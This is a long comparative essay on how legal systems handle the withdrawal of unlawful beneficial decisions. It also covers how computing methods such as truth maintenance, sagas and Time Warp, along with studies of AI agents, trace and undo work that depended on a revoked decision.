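A recipient who has to return money owes interest on it at five percentage points above the statutory base rate, from the date the decision lost its effect. If the withdrawal takes effect from the day of the award, interest can run from that day too. The authority may waive the interest, particularly when the recipient was not responsible for the problem and repays on time. In the original example, the town misread the map, so it would be hard to justify charging the club interest on the €3,000.

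According to lecture notes from Universität Bamberg (2008), a withdrawal is itself an administrative act, so the authority can withdraw it if it was unlawful. The original decision then revives, and everyone must treat it as though it had never lapsed. Someone who relied on the first withdrawal, perhaps by giving the grant money to a different club, may now have a reliance problem too.

### When a third party has challenged the decision

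Section 50 removes most of this protection when a third party has challenged a beneficial decision and the authority sets that decision aside during the objection procedure or court case to satisfy the challenge. The usual example is a neighbour who contests a building permit. If the authority concedes that the neighbour is right, the builder cannot invoke the one-year limit or the rules on protected reliance, or claim compensation under section 48 or 49.

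The builder knew, or could easily have found out, that the permit was in dispute, and took a risk by building anyway. A challenge would also achieve little if the builder could defeat it by finishing before the court ruled. The exception applies only so far as the reversal gives the challenger what they asked for, so an authority cannot use a small complaint as a pretext for cancelling everything.

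### Warning people in advance

An authority can reduce reliance in advance. Under section 36 it may limit a benefit to a set period, make it depend on an uncertain future event, attach obligations, or reserve the right to revoke it or add obligations later. A time limit resembles the certificates that expire on a fixed date, and a reserved right to revoke makes the decision almost provisional.

Grant-giving bodies use these powers routinely. The German town of Merseburg's standard grant conditions, *Allgemeine Nebenbestimmungen für Zuwendungen zur Projektförderung (ANBest-P)*, form part of each award notice. Recipients must report, for example, signs that the project will not achieve its purpose, or an application for insolvency. For grants above €50,000, they must also report money they cannot use within two months of payment. The town can then learn of a problem while there may still be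 unspent money to recover.

Section 36 also limits such warnings. If the applicant has a legal right to the benefit, the authority may attach conditions only where legislation permits them or where they ensure that the applicant meets the legal requirements. No condition may defeat the purpose of the decision. Without these limits, officials could easily add an unlimited revocation clause to every permit, which would undo the protection that section 49 gives.

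### France's four months

French authorities used to be able to withdraw an unlawful benefit for as long as somebody could still challenge it in court. If nobody had properly notified third parties, that period might never end. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, replaced this rule in its *Ternon* decision of 26 October 2001. Under the new rule, an authority that made an unlawful individual decision creating rights had four months from the date of the decision to withdraw it, unless legislation provided otherwise or the beneficiary asked for the withdrawal.

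France later codified the rule in article L. 242-1 of its Code on Relations between the Public and the Administration. The article covers both withdrawal, which is retrospective, and repeal, which applies only to the future. The four months run from the day of the decision, even if the authority discovers its mistake later. After that, with certain exceptions, the beneficiary is protected without having to prove any spending. The authority may act at any time against a decision obtained by fraud, and it may withdraw a subsidy at any time if the recipient has not met the conditions attached to it.

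The subsidy exception makes the youth club's position uncertain. If a French court treated being in the right district as a condition of the grant, the town could still reclaim the money after four months. If the court treated the award as an official's mistake, the club could keep all €12,000 after that time, including the €3,000 in its account.

This rule is much easier for a bank or a business partner to use than the German one. They need only count four months and check whether an exception applies, whereas in Germany they would have to find out what a particular official knows. But careless authorities lose public money for good, and recipients who would suffer little from repayment keep what they should never have received.

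### Reasonable time in EU law

The general case law sets no fixed deadline of this kind for EU institutions. In *Consorzio Cooperative d'Abruzzo v Commission* (1987), the European Court of Justice held that an institution may withdraw an unlawful favourable decision only within a reasonable time, and must take account of how far the recipient could have relied on the decision's legality. The Commission had waited more than two years before reducing a grant, and the court annulled the reduction. Even a prompt withdrawal may be unlawful. In *de Compte v Parliament* (1997), Parliament had acted within about three months, but the court found that the official had already acquired a legitimate expectation that his favourable decision would stand.

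EU law is much harsher on recipients of unlawful state aid (public support to businesses that can distort competition). The German state of Rhineland-Palatinate paid DM 8 million to the aluminium producer Alcan in 1983, before the Commission had approved the aid. The Commission ordered recovery in 1985, but the state did not withdraw the award until 1989, after the German one-year limit had passed. In *Land Rheinland-Pfalz v Alcan Deutschland* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the state still had to recover the money, even if it had behaved so poorly that doing so seemed a breach of good faith.

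The court reasoned that a diligent business should be able to check whether aid has gone through the required procedure. It was also wary of letting national deadlines prevent recovery, since a government that wanted to favour a local company could then miss the deadline on purpose. Germany's way of balancing reliance against legality works less well when the authority and the recipient both want the unlawful payment to stand.

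### The American duty to consider reliance

American courts more often ask whether an agency considered people's reliance on a decision than whether that reliance should prevent the agency from reversing it. *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. By the time the Department of Homeland Security announced the end of the programme in 2017, recipients had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses and bought homes.

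The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that the department had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered this reliance. The government had argued that the programme expressly created no substantive rights and granted protection for only two years at a time. The court thought these points might well weaken the recipients' case, but the department had to weigh them itself when it made its decision. It could, for example, have considered a later end date for people partway through a course or medical treatment. The ruling left the department free to try again with better reasons.

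*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows that the duty can give little protection. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told them to expect one standard of evidence and then rejected their applications under another. The Supreme Court restated the rule that an agency may change position if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives good reasons and considers serious reliance interests. It held unanimously that the agency's decisions on scientific evidence were consistent enough with its earlier guidance, which had avoided firm commitments. It sent a narrower dispute about marketing plans back to the lower court. An agency that keeps its guidance vague is therefore harder to accuse of changing position.

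Both cases concern changes of policy, not mistakes in individual awards. *Heckler v. Community Health Services of Crawford County* (1984) is closer to the youth club's situation. A non-profit home-care provider asked the private insurer that handled Medicare payments as the government's agent whether it could keep certain overlapping funds. The insurer repeatedly and wrongly said yes, and the provider spent the money in good faith on expanding its services. The Supreme Court let the government reclaim about $71,000, holding that the provider should have known the limits of the insurer's authority and should not have relied on oral advice.

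If Congress has set a procedure for reversing a decision, an agency may have to use it. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the FDA had to use the statutory process for reclassifying devices when it took back its clearance of a knee implant, and could not rely on a general power to correct its mistakes.

### England's delayed and prospective quashing orders

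English courts sometimes hold an authority to its promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled residents that a new facility would be their home for life, and the Court of Appeal would not let it close the facility without an overriding public interest. Section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, which Parliament added in 2022, covers a different situation, where a court finds an official act unlawful and must decide what to do about its effects.

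When a court quashes an unlawful act, the act normally counts as never having existed. Under section 29A the court may instead postpone the quashing, or remove or limit its retrospective effect, and may attach conditions in either case. To the extent that the court upholds the act, everyone must treat its validity as always having been "unimpaired by the relevant defect".

A prospective-only order protects people who relied on the act much more than a delayed order does. A delayed order keeps the act valid until a chosen date, but the quashing then applies from the beginning, including the period of delay, so a person who spends money during the delay is still at risk. A prospective-only order permanently preserves the act's past effects. If a rival club had the €12,000 grant quashed, the youth club would need a prospective-only order to have lasting security for the €9,000 it had spent.

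The court must consider, among other things, the nature of the defect, any harm to good administration, and the interests of both those who would benefit from quashing the act and those who have relied on it. English law is therefore more favourable to relying parties than section 50 of the German Act in one respect, because an English court can protect them even when a third party's challenge succeeds.

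Before 2022 the courts had doubts about delaying the quashing of an unlawful decision. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2010), the Treasury asked the Supreme Court to suspend the quashing of orders that froze the assets of suspected terrorists, so that banks would keep the accounts frozen. The Court had just held that the Treasury lacked the power to make those orders. The majority refused the request because a suspension could not give legal force to orders that had never had any. Section 29A now lets a court give such orders legal force.

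The better-known uses of the power have delayed when a quashing takes effect. In 2023 the High Court quashed an unlawful arrangement that limited how many unaccompanied asylum-seeking children Kent County Council took into its care, but it delayed the effect for a short period. In May 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Liberty, the High Court ruled that ministers had made unlawful regulations lowering the threshold for police restrictions on protests. It quashed the regulations but suspended its order while the government appealed. The Court of Appeal did not dismiss the appeal until May 2025, so the police could use the regulations for almost a year after the first ruling.

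### Do such orders leave victims without a remedy?

Critics of the 2022 reform objected that a person can win in court and get nothing. In *UNISON* (2017), the Supreme Court held that fees for bringing employment claims had been unlawful from the start, and the government refunded what people had paid. Under a prospective-only order, the fees would have stopped, but past payments would have counted as lawful. People convicted or deported under an unlawful rule could face the same problem. Few would have reason to bring a case if the most they could win was a better rule for others, and authorities would have less to fear from acting unlawfully.

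Defenders of prospective orders reply that if a court can only quash a decision in full, it will sometimes decline to quash it at all. When two students challenged higher university tuition fees in *Hurley and Moore* (2012), the High Court found that the minister had not properly carried out equality duties, but it declined to quash the fee regulations because doing so would disrupt universities and students. It only declared that the minister had acted unlawfully. A prospective order can do more than a declaration. The court must also consider the people who would benefit from ordinary quashing, and it could protect them by attaching conditions, such as requiring refunds. The original bill would have made the new orders the default in many cases, but Parliament removed that presumption.

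The reply is convincing for cases where the court would otherwise have refused to quash. It is much less convincing for people like the *UNISON* claimants, who would have won a full quashing order under the old law. A partial answer is to limit retrospective effect without removing it. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), the European Court of Justice held that its ruling on equal pay would not reopen past pay periods, except for workers who had already brought a claim. Section 29A is flexible enough to allow a similar order, which would preserve the incentive to sue but still leave out people who did not know they had a claim.

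The same variables recur across these systems, but they carry different weight:

| | Germany | France | EU institutions | United States | England, section 29A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Deceit, incorrect information or gross negligence forfeits protection | Fraud removes the deadline | Incorrect information weakens or defeats reliance | Recipients must know the limits of an official's authority | The court considers the nature of the defect |
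| **Time** | One year from full knowledge, except for deceit, threats or bribery | Four months from the decision, with exceptions | A reasonable time | No general fixed period | The court chooses when quashing takes effect |
| **Reliance** | Usually protects money already used; leads to compensation for permits | No individual proof needed after four months | Weighed, and can defeat even a quick withdrawal | The agency must consider it when changing policy | The court must consider it |
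| **Public interest** | Weighed against reliance | Largely built into the deadline and its exceptions | Weighed, and dominant for unlawful state aid | Weighed by the agency, which must give reasons | Includes harm to good administration |
| **Payment** | Reliance loss up to a cap, in specified cases | None under the four-month rule itself | None under the withdrawal test itself | None under the duty to consider reliance | None automatically, but conditions are possible |

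## Which later decisions fall when the first one falls?

When an authority reverses a decision, other people and machines may already have made decisions based on it. If the cascade (the fall of these later decisions) goes too far, it destroys sound work, but if it stops too early, it leaves decisions in force with nothing to support them.

Suppose a city lets a software agent approve changes in the use of buildings.

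- A: The agent approves the conversion of a warehouse into a nursery.
- B: The registrar registers the nursery, relying on the approval alone.
- C: The fire office issues a safety certificate. Its rules let it rely on either the approval, because the agent checked the fire plans, or an independent inspection. It has both on file.
- D: An engineer carried out that independent inspection.
- E: The education office agrees to pay for thirty places. It needs both the registration and the certificate.

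A planner later finds that the agent misread a map and approved a nursery on land reserved for industry. The planner reverses A retroactively, and the city has to work out what happens to B, C and E.

### Cascading aborts in databases

A database transaction is a group of operations that the database carries out completely or not at all. The database can abort a transaction and erase its changes until the transaction commits, after which the database guarantees that the results are permanent.

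Suppose one transaction adds a €500 deposit to an account. Before it commits, a second transaction reads the new balance and approves a €400 purchase. If the deposit bounces and the first transaction aborts, the second has relied on money that never arrived, so the database must abort it too. The database must also abort any transactions that read the second one's results, a process called a cascading abort.

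The cascade works only while the later transactions are still open. If the purchase had already committed, the database would have to break its guarantee or keep an approval based on a false balance. Database designers call such a sequence unrecoverable. To prevent it, they let a transaction read another's uncommitted data and continue working, but not commit until the other has committed. A stricter rule forbids reading uncommitted data at all, which prevents cascades but makes transactions wait longer.

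This recoverability rule protects later work only because a database never reverses a committed transaction. A retroactive override reverses a decision that was already final, as A was when the registrar used it. The registrar could imitate the rule by treating A as uncommitted until the city could no longer withdraw it. That would usually mean waiting four months under France's rule, but the wait might never end under Germany's, because the one-year limit there may never start to run.

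Database cascades are also indiscriminate. The database records that a transaction read a value, but not why, or whether a different value would have changed the result. A database-style cascade would revoke the fire certificate just because the fire office had opened the approval file.

### Truth maintenance

A program can be more selective if it stores reasons. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which keeps one or more justifications for each of its conclusions. Each justification lists the other conclusions it depends on. A conclusion stands if at least one of its justifications is complete. When the program loses a premise, it provisionally withdraws everything the premise was supporting, directly or indirectly. It then restores each conclusion that has another complete justification.

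For the nursery, the program would start by withdrawing B, C and E. It would then restore C, which has a second justification that needs only D. B stays withdrawn because its only justification needs A, and E stays withdrawn because it needs both B and C. The registrar and the education office have to reconsider, but the fire office doesn't. If the registrar then finds another lawful basis for registration, E can be restored without a new fire certificate.

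The surviving conclusions must have some support besides each other. Suppose the registrar's file cited the fire certificate, and the certificate cited the registration. After the first decision was reversed, the registration and the certificate would each still appear to have a reason, but neither would have independent support. Doyle's system rejects such circular support. A city whose offices routinely cite each other's files would need the same check.

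A justification can also require that some other conclusion be absent. Suppose the district has room for only one nursery and a rival met every other condition. The rival can be approved only if A is not in force, so it qualifies once A is reversed. A reversal can therefore bring other decisions into force as well as undo them, and a city that checks only the permissions based on A will miss the rival it turned away.

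### VERA's formula

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply a simpler version of this idea to AI agents that delegate authority to one another. They draw each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from the agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. Every chain of delegation starts at a root, a source of authority that everyone accepts. Let *G* be the whole graph, and let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that some chain of arrows connects to a root. If somebody revokes edge *e*, the agents that lose their authority are

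*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

where the minus sign means "leaving out". A program lists every agent it can reach from the roots, deletes *e*, and makes the list again. The agents missing from the second list are exactly those for which every chain back to a root passed through *e*.

The researchers compared this formula with two cruder methods in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one source. Across 1,960 revocations, removing authority from everything below the deleted edge was correct in only 35.7% of cases. Following the chain only as far as the revoking organisation's boundary was correct in 49.0%, and missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed that boundary. The workloads were controlled,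 so these percentages don't measure how often real systems would go wrong.

A formula that works for one reversal can fail when two happen at once. C survives if the city only reverses A or only discredits the inspection, because either D or A still supports it. An office that lists the effects of each reversal separately from the original graph, and then combines the two lists, will keep C even though nothing supports it any longer. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of revocations in randomly generated graphs, and this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. The office can avoid the mistake by deleting both edges before it makes the second list, or by updating the graph after each reversal.

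VERA concerns whether an agent still has authority to act, so using its formula to decide whether the agent's past decisions should stand is an analogy. The analogy fails for E. To apply the formula, we connect A and D to a root, then delete the edge from the root to A. The first list contains A, B, C, D and E. The second contains C, D and E, because a chain still runs from D through C to E. The formula therefore removes A and B but keeps E, the funding, even though the nursery no longer has the registration that the funding requires.

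This happens because the formula treats every incoming arrow as sufficient by itself. Liu and colleagues say that policies requiring approval from all parents, or from a minimum number of them, need a different formula. For decisions, we can fix the formula by replacing "reachable" with "supported". To find what is supported, we start with the facts and decisions that nobody has reversed, add any decision for which one complete set of grounds is present, and repeat until we can add nothing more. As with truth maintenance, A, B and E fall, and C stands.

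### The second actor's power

Computer scientists check whether there is still a reason for a later decision. Lawyers also ask whether the person who made the decision had the power to make it, and a decision can pass this test even after the only reason for it no longer holds.

On the traditional English view, an unlawful official act is void from the start. Taken literally, that would make every later act that depends on it void too. Forsyth, in *The legal effect of unlawful administrative acts*, avoids this result with the theory of the second actor, under which a later act is valid if its maker had legal power to act despite the first act's invalidity. An unlawful approval still exists in fact, even though it may have no legal existence, because somebody issued it and others read it.

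The theory leads to opposite results in two criminal cases. In *R v Wicks* (1997), a man charged with breaching a planning enforcement notice argued that the notice was unlawful. The House of Lords held that the offence required only a notice that was valid in form, so the court could convict him even if the council had been wrong to issue it. In *DPP v Head* (1959), the offence depended on a woman's legal status as a "mental defective". The medical certificate and ministerial order behind that status were defective, so the courts quashed the conviction.

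Parliament sometimes settles in advance whether a later decision stands. Under the Marriage Act 1949, a marriage in a registered building is valid even if nobody had certified the building as a place of worship. But if a couple knowingly marry on the authority of an expired certificate, the marriage is void. As in the German rules on withdrawal, people who know about the defect lose protection.

According to Forsyth, the theory does not protect everyone who reasonably relied on an official act, and two prison cases show why reliance isn't enough. In *Evans* (2000), a governor calculated a release date in good faith under the law as people then understood it. Later rulings showed that the calculation was wrong, and the prisoner recovered damages for 59 days of unlawful detention. Heywood's *Second actor theory* describes a Western Australian case with the opposite result. A parole board unlawfully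 cancelled the parole of a prisoner, Tulloh, in 2012, and a court quashed the cancellation in July 2014. Tulloh sued for false imprisonment, but the judge held that the prison authorities had detained him lawfully until the quashing. The statute required others to act on a cancellation order, and the chief executive could not be expected to investigate whether each one was valid.

The people affected by a later act therefore do not always benefit when it survives. In Tulloh's case, its survival protected his jailers from liability and left him without damages for that period.

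### Applying the theory to the nursery

The registrar's power might depend on "an approval issued by the city" or on "an approval lawfully issued by the city". Legislation often refers only to "an approval", and a court must then decide which is meant. If the approval only has to exist in fact, the registrar's decision (B) stands. The education office then has both the registration and the certificate it needs, so its decision (E) stands too. If the approval must be valid, B falls. E probably falls with it, but a court would have to interpret the education office's power separately, because that power might require only that the nursery be on the register when the office makes its decision.

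| Rule | B: registration | C: fire certificate | E: funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything downstream falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Any surviving chain is enough (VERA's formula) | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| One complete set of grounds must survive | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| Second actor theory, if each power needs valid grounds | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| Second actor theory, if an approval in fact is enough | Stands | Stands | Stands |

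The last row shows the main difference between the legal and computing approaches. Truth maintenance would never keep B, because B's only reason has gone. A court might keep it because the legislature meant registrars to act on approvals without investigating them. Keeping B makes sense if parents have enrolled children and staff have signed contracts, but much less sense if the approval was supposed to keep children away from contaminated land.

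The theory deals with first acts that were unlawful from the start. If the city had lawfully approved the nursery and later revoked the approval for the future only, the registrar would have had a valid approval to act on. B would be at risk only if registration required the approval to continue. The education office might owe the money for past months but not for future ones. A list of links between decisions may not show whether a condition must be met only once or continuously.

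### *Oudekraal*

The best-known application of the theory is South African. Pretorius (2020) recounts in *Oudekraal after Fifteen Years* how a provincial Administrator approved a new township on the Cape Peninsula in 1957. Over the next five years, the Surveyor-General approved a plan, the Registrar of Deeds acted on it, and the official gazette announced the township. In 1996 the landowner asked the local council to approve engineering plans. The council refused, saying that the development rights had lapsed because of missed filing deadlines.

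The Supreme Court of Appeal found that the approval had been invalid from the beginning, because the Administrator had either not known about burial sites on the land or had disregarded them. The court nevertheless held in 2004 that the council could not ignore the approval. The Surveyor-General and the Registrar had needed only an approval that existed in fact, since the legislature could not have expected them to check whether it was valid. Their acts had legal effect as long as no court set the approval aside.

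That protection was temporary. The court refused to declare the owner's rights secure, because someone might still bring a proper challenge. Someone did, and in 2007 the High Court set the approval aside, 50 years after the Administrator had granted it. The Supreme Court of Appeal later upheld that ruling. If a court applied *Oudekraal* to the nursery, the registration would have legal effect while A remained in place but would be open to challenge once a court set A aside. The theory would mainly protect what the registrar and others had done before that.

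South African law also restricts who can undo the first decision. In *Kirland* (2014), a health official returned from sick leave to find that a stand-in had approved two private hospitals under improper pressure from a politician. The official withdrew the approvals, but the Constitutional Court held that the official had to ask a court to set them aside, however flawed they were. Pretorius reads the case as leaving room for legislation that lets an official reverse a decision directly. Without such legislation, the planner's reversal of A would have no effect on B, C or E until a court had ruled.

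### *Majera* and decisions that rest on an absence

*Majera* (2021) is the reverse of the usual case, because the second decision depended on the first being void. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2021) sets out the facts. A tribunal released Majera, a Rwandan national facing deportation, on bail. It declined to impose the ban on unpaid work that the Home Secretary wanted, but later that day an immigration officer gave Majera a notice imposing it. The government argued that the bail order was void because it lacked a legally required instruction to report to an immigration officer at a stated time and place. In Doyle's terms, the ban could stand only if the bail order was "out".

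The court unanimously ruled against the government. Everyone must obey a court or tribunal order, even a defective one, until a court varies it or sets it aside. If the government had challenged the order properly, a judge would have considered the government's delay and any hardship to Majera. The government avoided that scrutiny by treating the order as void.

Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, also discussed unlawful acts by officials, though the case did not require him to. According to Administrative Law Matters' *The Relativity of Nullity* (2022), he called it an over-simplification to say that such acts have no legal effect. Treating them as if they had never existed could cause administrative chaos or expose innocent third parties to liability. He preferred "a more flexible approach" to a simple division between valid and void.

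In *TN (Vietnam)*, also decided in 2021, the same court added a causation test. An asylum seeker had lost her appeal under fast-track rules that a court later found unlawful because they created a risk of unfair hearings. The Supreme Court held that the result of her appeal did not fall automatically with the rules. She had to show that their unfairness had affected her own hearing, and she could not.

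The fire certificate might stand for the same reason, even without the engineer's inspection. The agent's mistake concerned a map of industrial land, and its check of the fire plans may have been sound. A link from A to C shows that the fire office used the approval, but the office may not have used the part that was wrong.

### Does the theory hide judicial discretion?

A judge who can consider how much chaos would follow if a later act were invalid may seem to choose the result and then attribute it to the statute. Heywood reports this objection from the legal scholar Mark Elliott, who also called the theory an elegant solution. Two other critics, Fleming and Robb, warned that concern for legal certainty can easily turn into protecting administrative convenience. They wanted courts to start with a strong bias towards keeping the state within the law.

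The reply is that consequences are part of the evidence for what a statute means. *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law* (Elliott and Murray, 2025) gives the example of a byelaw that turns out to be invalid. Courts have held that police may lawfully arrest someone under it, since officers could hardly do their work if every arrest depended on a byelaw's validity. But no court may convict a person of breaking an invalid byelaw, because the rule of law requires a real offence. Courts read the powers to arrest and to convict differently because the consequences differ. Forsyth likewise proposes general principles for interpreting statutes and rejects weighing certainty against legality case by case.

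This partly answers the objection, because once a court has decided that registrars need only an approval that exists in fact, the answer should be the same for every nursery under that statute, however sympathetic the operator. But it helps much less before the first ruling. Pretorius points out that legislation seldom states whether a later act needs a valid first act or merely an existing one, so courts have to rely on implied powers. He also finds something "slightly surreal" in the *Oudekraal* court's argument that officials could not have been expected to check the approval. That would almost always be true, so it hardly helps to separate the acts that should stand from those that should fall.

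Thomas Adams, another legal scholar, objects to the distinction. Adams argues that a decision with legal consequences exists in law, so calling its existence merely "factual" is artificial. Elliott and Murray answer that courts sometimes enforce a disputed order temporarily, before they know whether it is valid, so an act can have legal consequences without being valid. They also worry that under the alternative theory, in which unlawful acts are valid until a court quashes them, a defendant in a magistrates' court could not simply argue that the byelaw behind the charge was void.

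The practical difficulty for the registrar and the nursery is uncertainty. Drafters could remove much of it with a clause, like those in the Marriage Act, that specifies whether a registration survives the loss of the planning approval and whether the operator's knowledge of the defect matters.

### Dependency records

All these methods except the crudest need stored information. A dependency record links a decision to the later decisions and actions that used it. For the nursery, a bare list showing that B, C and E came after A would support only a total cascade. An exact cascade would also require a record that C had a second ground and that E needed two grounds together. The city would need to know which part of the approval each office used, and which power that office was exercising, to apply the legal tests.

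In the tests by Liu and colleagues, working out who lost authority took about two milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents, and checking the digital signatures on the evidence took almost half a second. Collecting complete and honest records is harder than doing the calculation. Someone who wanted C to fall could leave the engineer's inspection out of the file, and the certificate would then seem to have lost its only support. VERA guards against the equivalent trick by requiring the organisation behind each agent to sign a full list of the delegations that the agent has accepted. In a test, the checker rejected all 40 forged results that left out a surviving delegation.

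The opposite trick is to add a ground after the reversal. Even if the fire office had never looked at the inspection report, it could put it in the file and claim to have relied on it all along. The report may justify a new certificate, but it doesn't show that the old one had a second ground. Offices therefore need to record their grounds when they decide. Where the records are incomplete, the city can use fences to hold back new effects of B, C and E while somebody checks which of those decisions should stand.

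As far as the research literature shows, AI agents rarely keep such records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents whose stored information carries over from one task to the next. It proposes a property called rollback traceability, under which every action is linked to the stored records that justified it. If one of those records later proves false, an operator can find the decisions and outside effects that depended on it.

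Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any mechanism for rolling back decisions affected by it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues present the counts as estimates from a selected body of work, not a census, and commercial systems may have features that no paper describes. But they deliberately searched for work on rollback and related controls, so the shortage is unlikely to be due only to where they looked.

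An agent may also be able to roll back its own memory to an earlier copy without having a record of who acted on what it said in the meantime. The survey places 23 works mainly under multi-agent systems and shared information, where one agent's mistake can become another's starting point, but none of them deal with rollback.

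## How can work built on a revoked decision be undone?

Once a city or a company knows which later decisions are no longer valid, it still has to deal with what people and machines have done because of them. A program can restore earlier copies of the organisation's own files, but it can't undo a supplier's shipment or a customer's decision to go elsewhere after reading a refusal.

An output can be recalled only until the commit point, when it leaves the system. A clerk can delete a refusal letter while it is still in the city's print queue, but once the post van has left, the city can only send a second letter. A database commit is a different event and may come earlier. For example, a company's database may commit a payment order at noon, while the order waits in a file that goes to the bank at six. Until six, the company can still remove it.

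Brown and Patterson (2003) note in *Undo for Operators* that a common family of recovery methods forbids rollback past an output that has left the system. That rule doesn't help after a retroactive override, because someone outside the system has usually already acted on the decision.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published *Sagas* in 1987, for database jobs so long that they would otherwise lock other users out. They split a long job into short transactions, each of which commits by itself, and paired each one with a compensating action. If the job fails after step *j*, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

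*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

A compensating action has to change the current data rather than restore a saved value. If a flight had 40 reservations before *T*₁ and 41 after it, *C*₁ must subtract one from the current number, because writing 40 back into the database could erase bookings other people have made since.

Suppose an agent approves an employee's trip to a conference in Lisbon. It books a flight for €420, a hotel room for €600 and a conference ticket for €300. A manager then reverses the approval, and the software undoes the three bookings in reverse order.

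| Compensating action | What happens | Money back |
|---|---|---|
| *C*₃: return the conference ticket | The organiser refunds it in full | €300 |
| *C*₂: cancel the hotel room | The hotel refuses, because free cancellation ended at noon | €0 |
| *C*₁: cancel the flight | The airline keeps a €60 fee | €360 |

The company recovers half of its €1,320 only if the software goes on to *C*₁ after *C*₂ fails. Retrying *C*₂ would help if the hotel's server had been down, but not if the hotel is applying its terms. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested that a person could deal with a compensating action that cannot finish, and the saga would then continue. Here a person might persuade the hotel to give a credit, or send a colleague to Lisbon instead. If the airline allows a name change, the colleague could use the flight too, and cancelling it automatically would have been a mistake. But if the software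 waits for a person, the flight's cancellation deadline may pass.

Steps need to be undone in reverse order only where one depends on another. These three bookings are independent, so if the manager had acted at 11:50, the software should have cancelled the room first. A record of which bookings depend on others would show that this order was possible.

Sagas were designed for jobs that fail halfway, so a saga program's records have little use once the last step succeeds. A retroactive override may come weeks later, and to prepare for one, the company has to keep the booking references, prices and cancellation terms for as long as a manager might still reverse the approval.

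Garcia-Molina and Salem's method also does not notify anyone who saw the result of a step before its compensating action ran. If the agent bought the last conference ticket, *C*₃ puts it back on sale but doesn't tell the person who had heard that the event was sold out.

### Did the refund go through?

A compensating action can itself go wrong. Suppose the connection drops while the company is asking the airline to refund the €360. As with the freezer deposit, the company can't tell whether the request went through, so it risks getting two refunds if it asks again and none if it gives up.

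*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this uncertainty in ordinary actions such as payments and database changes. Each trial ran twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault in which the action succeeded but the agent never got the confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs across 12 workflows. Where the normal run had succeeded, the run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials.

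The newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 each recovered in about a fifth of the trials they could complete normally, and they caused duplicates in 66% and 51% of all trials, respectively.

The best remedy was for the receiving server to support idempotency keys, which are labels on requests that let it recognise a repeat and ignore it. Only three of the 12 services supported them at first. When the researchers added support to the rest, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of the trials they could complete normally, with no duplicates. An agent can also check what happened before it tries again, which raised recovery from 43% to 75% on four workflows.

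Agents have an extra difficulty with keys because a language model writes its request from scratch each time (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). If the second request for the refund is worded differently, a key derived from the first may not match it.

Interrupted actions were much harder to repair. When a fault occurred while the outside system was partway through a change, retries and idempotency keys recovered no runs. Checking first recovered 26%, all in the one workflow where the agent could see how far the change had got and could finish it. Sah and colleagues did not test faults during a compensating action. They also did not test sagas, because the services had no registered actions for reversing earlier ones. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about refunds, but they are relevant because a refund request crosses the same unreliable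 connection as a payment.

### Time Warp

David Jefferson's *Virtual Time* (1985) describes Time Warp, a method that follows the consequences of a mistake from one computer to the next. Jefferson designed it for simulations that run on many computers at once. Each computer simulates part of the world and runs ahead without waiting for the others. If it then receives a message about a simulated time it has already passed, it has to go back to that time.

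Suppose three computers simulate the airports at Oslo, Hamburg and Vienna. In the simulation, a plane leaves Oslo at 10:00, and Oslo's computer sends Hamburg's a message that the plane will land at 11:30. Hamburg's computer processes the landing and sends Vienna's a message that the plane will arrive at 13:00. Then Oslo's computer receives a late message that fog closed the runway at 9:50.

1. Oslo's computer restores a saved copy of its state from before 9:50 and simulates the morning again with the fog.
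2. It sends Hamburg an anti-message, a copy of the original message with the opposite sign.
3. If Hamburg's computer has not yet processed the landing, the message and anti-message delete each other. If it has, it goes back to its state before 11:30 and sends Vienna an anti-message of its own.
4. If an anti-message overtakes the original, it waits and deletes the original on arrival.

The corrections spread until no wrong messages are left. Each computer keeps a record of what it received and sent, so no central office needs a list of everyone who relied on the Oslo flight.

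Rolling back also discards sound work. Hamburg's computer has to repeat everything after 11:30, including a landing from Madrid that the fog didn't affect. A later variant, lazy cancellation, limits how far the rollback spreads. Hamburg's computer redoes its own work first, and sends the anti-message only if the new run no longer produces the same message. If a spare plane makes the flight to Vienna on time, Vienna's computer may not have to roll back.

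Time Warp cannot unprint a page, so it delays printing until no rollback can affect the result. It determines when that is by calculating global virtual time, the earliest time on any computer's simulated clock or any message still in transit. If the three clocks show 10:20, 11:45 and 13:10, and a message stamped 10:05 is in transit, global virtual time is 10:05. No computer will have to roll back further than that, so the system can print the results from before 10:05 and delete most of its older saved states.

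An office has no such figure unless a law or contract supplies one, as France's four-month limit largely does.

Time Warp also requires every computer to keep its old states and roll back whenever it receives an anti-message. A bank would rightly refuse those terms, because anyone who could forge an anti-message could undo the bank's work.

### Rewind, repair, replay

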